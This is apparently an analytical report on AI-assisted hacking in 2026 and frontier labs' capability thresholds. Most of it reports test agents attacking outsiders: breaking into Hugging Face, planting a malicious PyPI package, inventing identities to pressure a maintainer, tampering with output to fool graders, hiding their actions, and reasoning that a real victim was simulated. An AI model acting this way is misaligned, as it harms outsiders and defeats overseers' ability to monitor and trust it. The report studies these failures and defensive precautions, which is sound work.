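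Google's findings cover misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as its own, which gives Google a broader view than Anthropic had in 2025. But Google published them alongside *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which promotes a Google security product. Evidence that attackers have adopted a tool also doesn't show how many more victims they have had as a result.

### Official warnings

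Government agencies have less reason to sell a product, and in the autumn of 2026 they began reporting more attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) covers a November 24th statement in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using agents. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The NCSC called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

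Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that rate, October would have had about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the monthly figure in spring.

It is less clear how much of the increase is due to AI. Observers think many of the breaches involved it, but other causes can also raise the number of reports, and the count doesn't separate them. If criminals break into one supplier, for instance, dozens of its customers may each have to file a report. The rise is too large to ignore and fits what the NCSC saw in the same months, but it would be a mistake to attribute all 830 reports to agents.

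On December 5th the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026). A campaign can target power companies or hospitals without getting into any of them, so the warning is better evidence of what attackers are trying to do than of the harm they have done.

### More attacks with old methods

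People with different interests agree that attackers mainly use AI to do familiar things faster. The NCSC and Baciu say so, and Clark found no new technique in the JadePuffer attack. Happe and colleagues reached a similar view after reading misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

This is only mildly reassuring, because most organisations have old weaknesses, and JadePuffer exploited some that had been public for years. Clark argues that agents make it practically free to try every flaw anyone has ever published. If that is right, publishing a flaw now endangers users for as long as they run the flawed version, rather than only until attackers lose interest. Old announcements can't be withdrawn now, so this is mostly an argument for patching old systems.

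The record could also be misleading about what the best agents can do. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, and many of the attackers the NCSC described used cheap open-weight models. The absence of novel attacks by people with weaker models is little evidence of what they would do with stronger ones.

An AI company can detect misuse only of its own models, and only the part it recognises. Malpedia's catalogue page for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists 37 labels for separate actors under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, but a longer list may reflect better detection as well as more misuse. When criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company sees it. Investigators then have to look for signs such as chatty comments and oddly regular timing, which a careful attacker could remove. This suggests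 that there are more attacks than the public cases show, and that clumsy attacks are overrepresented in those cases. Counts based on suspicion can be too high, because by late 2026 AI was an easy explanation for any rise in hacking.

So far there is more evidence that existing attackers are doing more than that newcomers are joining them. The spies of 2025 were professionals, and the criminal who attacked the schools was using an established gang's ransomware. JadePuffer matches no known group, so its operator is the best candidate for a newcomer, though a weak one. Newcomers would be hard to recognise anyway, because investigators usually see what an attacker did but rarely learn who it was. Carlini's worry about the separation of ability from desire remains plausible for hacking, but there is little direct evidence for it.

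### Cathedral and Anthropic

All these attackers meant harm. In an October 2026 case, however, the people directing the agents said they were doing research. Cathedral, a security startup, announced that its agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) gives both companies' accounts.

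Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said the agents had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

The companies disagree about whether Cathedral had permission, though neither treats this as a theft by criminals. A bug bounty gives strangers permission in advance, but only within limits, and Anthropic says Cathedral exceeded them. Cathedral's appeal to the standards of researchers doesn't fully answer this, because following a profession's customs isn't the same as having the owner's consent. Both companies also have an interest in their own version, since a startup gains from having broken into a famous AI company, and the AI company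 would like the break-in to look small.

The customers whose details the agents exposed hadn't consented, and it isn't clear that Anthropic could have consented for them or for the maker of the other software. Good intentions make it much less likely that somebody will sell or misuse those details, so the harm to them is probably far smaller than in a criminal attack, but it isn't zero.

The case is a problem for any safeguard that depends on intent, because spies who conceal their purpose and researchers who plan to publish can ask a model for the same steps, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Permission is easier to check, at least in principle, because the system's owner can confirm it. It would also have to specify where the agent must stop. A human tester who gets into a network can phone somebody before opening the salary records. An agent may reach those records in the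 middle of the night, so the people who direct it need to agree with the owner beforehand on whether it may open them.

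## Agents that attack when nobody asked them to

Cathedral chose its own target, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI each found that agents they were testing had attacked outsiders without being told to. The testers had told the agents to attack practice systems.

### Intent without a mind

We can ask whether such an agent intended its attack without deciding whether a machine has a mind. An agent intends a result, in a limited sense, if it keeps adjusting its actions towards that result as circumstances change. A chess program intends to win in this sense. If its opponent blocks one attack, the program finds another, and it will give up its queen if that leads to checkmate. The opponent does best to treat the program as trying to win, and doesn't need to believe that it wants anything.

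Researchers can test for this kind of intent by changing the circumstances. Suppose a security firm asks an agent to get a file out of a practice copy of the booking program, and the agent breaks into a real dental clinic. If it overshot its task and attacked the clinic to get the file, it should leave the clinic alone when it has an easier way. If it mistook the clinic for part of the exercise, it should stop when it learns that the clinic is real. If it is seeking harm, it would keep damaging the clinic after it had the file, or even when the damage made the file harder to get.

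The clinic may lose the same records in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Clearly labelling the practice systems would help with an agent that makes honest mistakes but would do little about one that overshoots.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. The agents were supposed to write exploits inside a sealed environment, but some looked for the answers instead, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. They reached the internet on July 8th. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions, and they broke into its systems between July 10th and 13th.

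The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service. They copied four private code repositories and obtained log-in details and a limited amount of internal data. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on July 16th, before anybody had connected it with OpenAI. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19th one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged separate activity by the agents inside OpenAI's own network. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20th, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection the next day.

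OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In May agents in training had begun leaving messages for each other in a shared internal service, and some had got onto the internet. One of the company's teams saw this. On June 27th a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage of the shared service. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on July 7th, and agents got out again the next day.

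Some of ExploitGym's flaws may be impossible to exploit, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%). Agents working on separate tasks had turned the shared service into a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work. So they mostly exceeded their limits when they couldn't succeed within them, as one would expect of agents that overshoot.

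OpenAI also found that its own training had rewarded this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received a reward for the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more as training went on, though nobody had set out to teach this. OpenAI points out that users often want clever shortcuts, so it is hard to say which ones training should discourage.

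Some agents tampered with their own output so that the automatic grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. OpenAI saw little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers, so this deceit seems to have been aimed at raising the score too. OpenAI explains the break-in as cheating, which doesn't require the agents to have been confused about whether Hugging Face was real. The break-in is the clearest example of overshooting among the summer's cases.

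### Anthropic's incidents

On July 30th Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a practice machine. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because the environment was set up incorrectly. The same outside partner had built all the exercises.

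Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading users' data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts and then stopped. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then broken into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

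Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It retracted this in its September assessment, admitting that it had made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now saw two faults in the models: "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", which means continuing with a task that might harm somebody.

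Opus 4.7 comes closest to an honest mistake. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed it was the assigned target. The model was careless, because it rarely questioned this assumption, but it went ahead much less often when Anthropic replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy, and stopped attacking as soon as it recognised its error. But when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

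Mythos 5's behaviour is the hardest to explain as a mistake, because its belief about whether the system was real made so little difference to what it did. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence without the task history, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In the replay, stronger hints that the system was real made the model say more often that it might cause real harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. At several points in the original run, it had noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

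### AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times in late July while testing a new cyber range alongside an old one. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

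In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed odd traffic on the morning of July 28th and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) sums up Anthropic's own verdict on the model as severe overreach and dishonesty.

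AISI's agents coordinated with each other and concealed their actions, neither of which Anthropic had found in its own four incidents. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The nine runs therefore weren't independent, so nine in 43 is a rough guide to how often a fresh Mythos 5 would behave this way.

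AISI accepts part of the blame. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) uses "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people give it. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, which fits what OpenAI found about impossible tasks. But Mythos 5 sometimes attacked outsiders even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

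### Replaying the attack

In October AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had simply been confused. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the model from the point just before it submitted its malicious code. Agents on long tasks keep a running summary of what they have done. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, in which they suggested or said outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, in a simulation where it couldn't affect anybody. They ran 25 trials with each number of added statements they tried.

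The researchers also stopped the model and asked it directly about the situation. With about four edits in place, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet when they let it carry on with the task instead, it continued the attack in every trial they ran, even with all 16 edits. (They counted preparing an attack as continuing one, which makes the rate somewhat higher than a count of completed attacks would be.)

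They then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 trials. Learning that the victim was real had made no difference to Mythos 5, but this instruction greatly reduced its attacks. An agent that had honestly believed the victim was not real should have stopped when it learned otherwise, and an agent intent on harm would have had little reason to follow the instruction. Mythos 5 behaved much as we would expect of an agent that overshoots, treating anything nobody has forbidden as allowed.

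Three in 25 is still too many for the instruction to be reliable, and with so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The instruction also appeared in the model's own notes, and Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a limit would usually come from the user or the developer. Models might obey it more reliably if it came from one of them, but the researchers didn't test that.

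When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. They listed 15 types of bad reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers, the model treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a made-up world, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never send it after a stranger, so this person couldn't be a stranger. That argument assumes the exercise had sent it after the person, but the model had found the project by itself.

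Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task, though they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but didn't become more frequent as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of AISI's suspicion. There is decent evidence that Mythos 5 reasoned this way, but the cause isn't settled.

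None of the cases shows an agent seeking harm for its own sake. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its incidents, and AISI thinks its agents were trying to solve the range. This is only partly reassuring, because the maintainer would have had malicious code in his project whatever the agent's goal.

### Whether newer models do it less

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether other models would do the same. They gave eight models 100 invented scenarios, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

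| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
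| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zeros should be read alongside the last column. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack mainly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might deliver one where the attack is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low as well, since it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

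Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, while OpenAI's got worse from one version to the next. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason for the improvement. Anthropic gives some of the credit to training. It found that adding alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognise when they are being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly true, and separating them would require a test that the models don't recognise as one.

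A model that suspects the people and services around it are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality, which biases the results in the opposite direction. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tools were returning invented results. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. But models also call real surroundings fake, so such a remark isn't enough reason to discount what a model does next. Mythos 5 called a real maintainer fake, and OpenAI has reported similar remarks in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which is real work.

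Anthropic's replication of its PyPI incident produced much higher rates than AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% respectively in AISI's scenarios. A likely reason is that Anthropic's exercise had no solution within the rules. The newer models seem much better behaved when such a solution exists or might exist, but only somewhat better when there is none. Neither study covers Mythos 5.2, which came out later.

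### The objection that the safeguards were off

AISI had given its agents internet access and turned off the filters that block dangerous requests. On this view, an agent instructed to hack would unsurprisingly hack somebody. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, held the institute responsible, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies".

The objection is largely right for ordinary customers. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, the version it sells to the public, would have blocked its three main incidents. In OpenAI's early experiments, agents attacked out-of-bounds systems less than 1% as often as before when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product. AISI stresses that the public can't buy the models in the form it tested.

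The filters would also block the work of researchers who study attacks, as OpenAI's filters did with GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. Approved defenders work without some of these protections. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the filters built into Fable 5.

The filters also exist to stop people from misusing a model, whereas its training is supposed to keep it from attacking strangers of its own accord, and that training was still in place. Five of the seven models AISI tested took no unsanctioned action in a combined 44 runs. If they had taken such actions as often as Mythos 5 did, at least one would almost certainly have shown up in those runs. They may have been no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, since at its rate of one run in 35 there was still a 28% chance of seeing none. AISI's choices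 made the attacks possible, but they don't explain why one model was so much more likely to attack.

AISI deliberately allowed access to the open internet, and Anthropic's partner did so by accident. OpenAI had tried to prevent it, but its agents found a way round, so unrestricted access doesn't explain that break-in.

AISI knows of no clear sign of similar attacks outside testing, but there is at least one milder case. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a popular Python library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent did not break into any system, but like Mythos 5, it treated a volunteer's refusal as an obstacle.

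### Running such tests now

In earlier debates about attack research, people compared the harm from publishing a flaw with the harm from keeping quiet about it. They assumed that researchers hurt nobody by looking for flaws on their own machines. That assumption is no longer safe with agents, so researchers have to consider the risk to outsiders even before they find anything to publish.

The easiest precaution is to state what the agent may attack. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents did so. An explicit limit stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 replays, and Opus 4.7 responded well to hints about permission. Researchers can also let the agent report failure and stop. Testing the limits of a model's ability will involve some tasks that turn out to be impossible, and an agent that can give up has less reason to look for a way around them. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit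 before it attacked anyone.

Instructions that fail one time in eight can't replace technical limits, though. AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access for each test and is adding controls on which addresses an agent can reach. This makes the tests somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker would have the whole internet. OpenAI's experience suggests that a single barrier isn't enough, since its agents got out through a service they were supposed to use. The company now wants several barriers that don't depend on one another.

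A person or program also has to monitor the test while it runs. AISI shut its test down within an hour of the first alert, but it had no monitoring designed for the purpose, and the agents had already been active for three days. OpenAI got an alert in June but let the run continue. It seems better to stop the run first and investigate afterwards, since stopping a benchmark needlessly wastes only some time and computing power.

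Monitors should judge an agent mainly by its actions. Anthropic tested a monitor that read the models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour.

Researchers who ran such tests before July should check their old records for attacks. AISI had searched about 40,000 earlier transcripts by the time iTnews reported on the case. The fourth Anthropic incident shows that a search can easily miss an attack. If an agent did attack somebody, the testers owe the victim a warning. The agent may also have found a zero-day in another company's product. This happened to OpenAI, which reported the flaws to the maker.

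Large organisations can do all this more easily than a small university group with nobody to monitor runs overnight. Such a group can still test attacking agents against copies of real software on isolated machines. It will learn less about how an agent would behave on a live network, but it can measure whether the agent finds the flaw and writes an exploit for it.

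## Where to draw the line, and who says it has been crossed

When a monitoring tool warned OpenAI in June that agents were scanning its research network, the staff on call had to decide on the spot whether to stop the run, and they let it continue. People tend to judge badly in that position, because stopping has an immediate downside and the danger is still uncertain. A capability threshold lets a developer or researcher make part of the decision earlier, in a calmer moment, by naming a level of ability and promising to act differently once a model reaches it.

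### If-then statements

Carlini writes such promises for himself as if-then statements. For example, he supports releasing language models openly as long as they can't easily help somebody produce something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. Someone who thinks models will never get that far can agree to this as readily as someone who expects it next year. If it does happen, both will have already decided how to respond.

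Carlini's comparison of hammers and debuggers with uranium shows why the condition is hard to write for software. A hammer doesn't become more dangerous over time, but a model that is harmless this year may have a successor that isn't. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but nobody has a similar instrument for a hacking agent, whose score depends on its scaffold, the number of tries and the budget. The debugger has also become a weaker comparison since Carlini used it, because a debugger leaves the hard thinking to its user, while an agent that writes the exploit does that thinking itself.

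Carlini's example sets the line at nuclear weapons, which is much too high to guide someone who publishes attacks on browsers. The AI companies have tried to define lines specifically for hacking.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model reaches "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

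If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises to have safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be good enough for that level. OpenAI intends these measures to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

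In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On August 7th 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and by September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level.

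OpenAI made both announcements because it couldn't rule out that a model was over the line, before it had shown that one was. That seems right, since tests often understate what a model could do with a larger budget. It also means the company will sometimes restrict a model unnecessarily.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. In August it paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. The rest continued, with isolated test environments and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI kept its word if those requirements are the framework's Critical standard, but it didn't describe them that way in its announcement, and it was judging its own compliance. Under the framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the top leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

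### Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's rules

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single level for hacking, called "cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets alert thresholds, which a model should trigger before it reaches that level. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that such levels mark the point at which an unmitigated model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

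Google's line is based on harm, so anything that makes attacks worse can count towards it, including a lower price or help for beginners. But two people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed the line. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and its framework doesn't list which models have reached the level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

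Google may also consider what other companies have released. It reasons that its own release adds little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a similar excuse for publishing research, that someone else will publish it anyway, which every group can make about every other group. Google's version is easier to defend because attackers can already use the rival's model, whereas a researcher who expects to be scooped is only guessing. But if each company follows the least careful one, the line will still shift toward riskier releases.

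Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for hacking. The current version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on December 2nd. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Hacking comes under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with a new law and which sorts models into tiers of capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 also reports hacking tests separately from the tests under the main policy. It describes the model's hacking abilities as the strongest overall of any model Anthropic had released. That comparison with earlier models doesn't establish whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed any fixed line.

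Anthropic's original policy was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

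That could be true, but it weakens the policy as an if-then statement. Carlini's method works only if people don't change the "then" after the "if" has happened, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July. Some revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but a reader can't easily tell whether a company revised its policy because it learned something or because its old promise became inconvenient.

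A company can also stop without a threshold. On November 30th Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks for its next model, to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes this as a delayed release, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) as delayed training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

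The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic will make a real sacrifice for safety. It also fits the policy, in which Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments don't cover. But outsiders couldn't have predicted the delay from the policy's thresholds, and Anthropic has stated no test they could use in January to check whether it should be satisfied.

### What the definitions measure

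METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a hacking threshold in a sample policy that developers can adapt, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model crosses the threshold when it can carry out damaging attacks by itself at a cost comparable to or below that of human experts. METR counts a model as having reached this point if it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. The draft does not bind any company, and METR warns that its protections may not be enough, but it is useful for comparison because it specifies a cost limit and a numerical test.

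| Threshold | What the model can do | How hard the target is | Human help | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations | Little or none | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits of all severities, or carry out new kinds of attack | Many hardened critical systems for the exploits, hardened targets for the attacks | None, or a general goal | Not stated |
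| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Add severe expected harm by helping with high-impact attacks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR's example | Carry out damaging attacks | Not stated | None | Comparable to human experts, or less |

None of these definitions mentions beginners. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons does, since a model reaches High by giving "novices" meaningful help. For hacking, OpenAI mentions beginners only in the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s broader description of the risk, which includes lowering the barriers to entry for malicious people. The omission may do little harm for now, because there is more evidence of existing attackers expanding their activity than of newcomers joining them.

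A model probably crossed METR's task-length threshold in the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview solved every AISI task of that length, but there were only six, each a separate puzzle, so the result doesn't show that the model could carry out a damaging attack on a real company. A numerical threshold is easier to check than Google's, but a model can reach the number before it has the ability the number is meant to indicate.

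### Three agents that are hard to classify

Suppose an agent is as good as the best human experts but costs $2 million for each exploit. OpenAI's Critical level doesn't depend on price, so the agent would qualify if it could attack enough hardened systems without help. But it might not clearly qualify for the lower High level, because an agent that costs more than a team of people hasn't removed a bottleneck. OpenAI considers cost when it decides which kinds of risk to track, but not explicitly when it rates a model. Under METR's definition, the agent wouldn't qualify until its price fell to roughly what experts cost.

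Whether $2 million is expensive depends on the target. In 2024, one broker was offering $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone, so the agent would be cheap for that purpose if its exploits were as reliable as those buyers expect. It would be too expensive to use on a target of little value, such as a dentist's appointment records.

The price is also unlikely to stay at $2 million. The number of tokens that Claude models needed for a successful attack on a smart contract fell by about two-thirds in roughly six months. If this agent's costs fell as fast, an exploit would cost about $220,000 after one year and $25,000 after two. A developer that waits for the price to match human experts' will have little time left to prepare. Anthropic allows for this in its threshold for automated AI research, which a model meets if it could replace the company's researchers at up to five times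 their cost. At the rate above, that margin would give about nine months' warning. It seems sensible to include a similar margin in a threshold for hacking.

Suppose an agent costs ten cents a try, uses only known vulnerabilities, and gets into one in every hundred small companies it attacks. Each break-in costs $10, so an attacker with $100,000 could break into 10,000 companies. The agent fits the general idea of OpenAI's High level because it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, but it doesn't find new flaws and can't get into reasonably hardened targets. It meets METR's definition on cost but not on skill.

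It would also struggle to cause harm on the scale the companies have in mind. If each break-in costs the victim $10,000, the whole campaign does $100 million of damage. Two thousand such campaigns would do $200 billion, about the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. OpenAI says it has other protections for smaller harms. In April Google DeepMind introduced lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe, but none for hacking. Yet this agent is the closest of the three to what Britain's NCSC reported in the autumn, when attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent without becoming novel. The companies wrote the thresholds for catastrophes, so a company can comply with all of them while ordinary computer crime gets much worse.

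Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox but rarely managed to write a working exploit for it. OpenAI mentions discovery and exploitation together in its High level, so a model that only finds flaws would probably fall short of that level. It could still meet Google's definition if it supplied flaws to people who already knew how to exploit them.

Anthropic in effect draws a line here in its products, letting every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities while its filters block riskier kinds of work. This makes sense because a defender can fix a flaw without writing an exploit, and most attackers need one. The line protects less when the flaw is as easy to use as the one in the booking program, and it fails if the attacker can pass the discovery to another model. It also may not hold for the next model, since Mythos Preview, which followed Opus 4.6, was far better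 at writing exploits.

### The researchers' dispute

As early as October 8th 2025, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers in sophistication". Schneier had defended full disclosure in 2001. The paper's evidence came from the summer of 2025. The company XBOW had reached the top of the American leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, after its AI submitted more than 1,000 flaws in a few months. Seven teams in a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, had found 54 flaws in four hours of computing time. Criminals had started to use models for extortion, and free attack tools built around models were spreading.

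Most of that evidence concerns how many flaws agents could find and how quickly, so it is little help in judging whether they matched elite hackers. At the end of 2025, Irregular still found models unreliable in long attacks. The claim about sophistication was therefore premature, though by spring 2026 it was at least arguable for writing exploits.

Adkins and colleagues also proposed a different line, arguing that an agent doesn't have to be better than people to be useful, as long as it excels in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. By that standard, agents had probably crossed the line already, because they were clearly faster. But a port scanner from the 1990s would also pass on speed, so the standard works better as a list of things to watch than as a threshold.

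Adkins and colleagues claimed that people could no longer count on having time to patch, or on secrecy about a flaw's details to stop attackers. Of their claims, this one had the largest consequences for attack research, but it was too strong as a general statement. Seven months later, the best model in ExploitGym had the details of each flaw and still exploited only 5% of them with the usual defences on. Adkins and colleagues were more cautious about defence. They imagined researchers, software makers and finally whole networks using agents to find and repair flaws continuously, but called these forecasts speculation.

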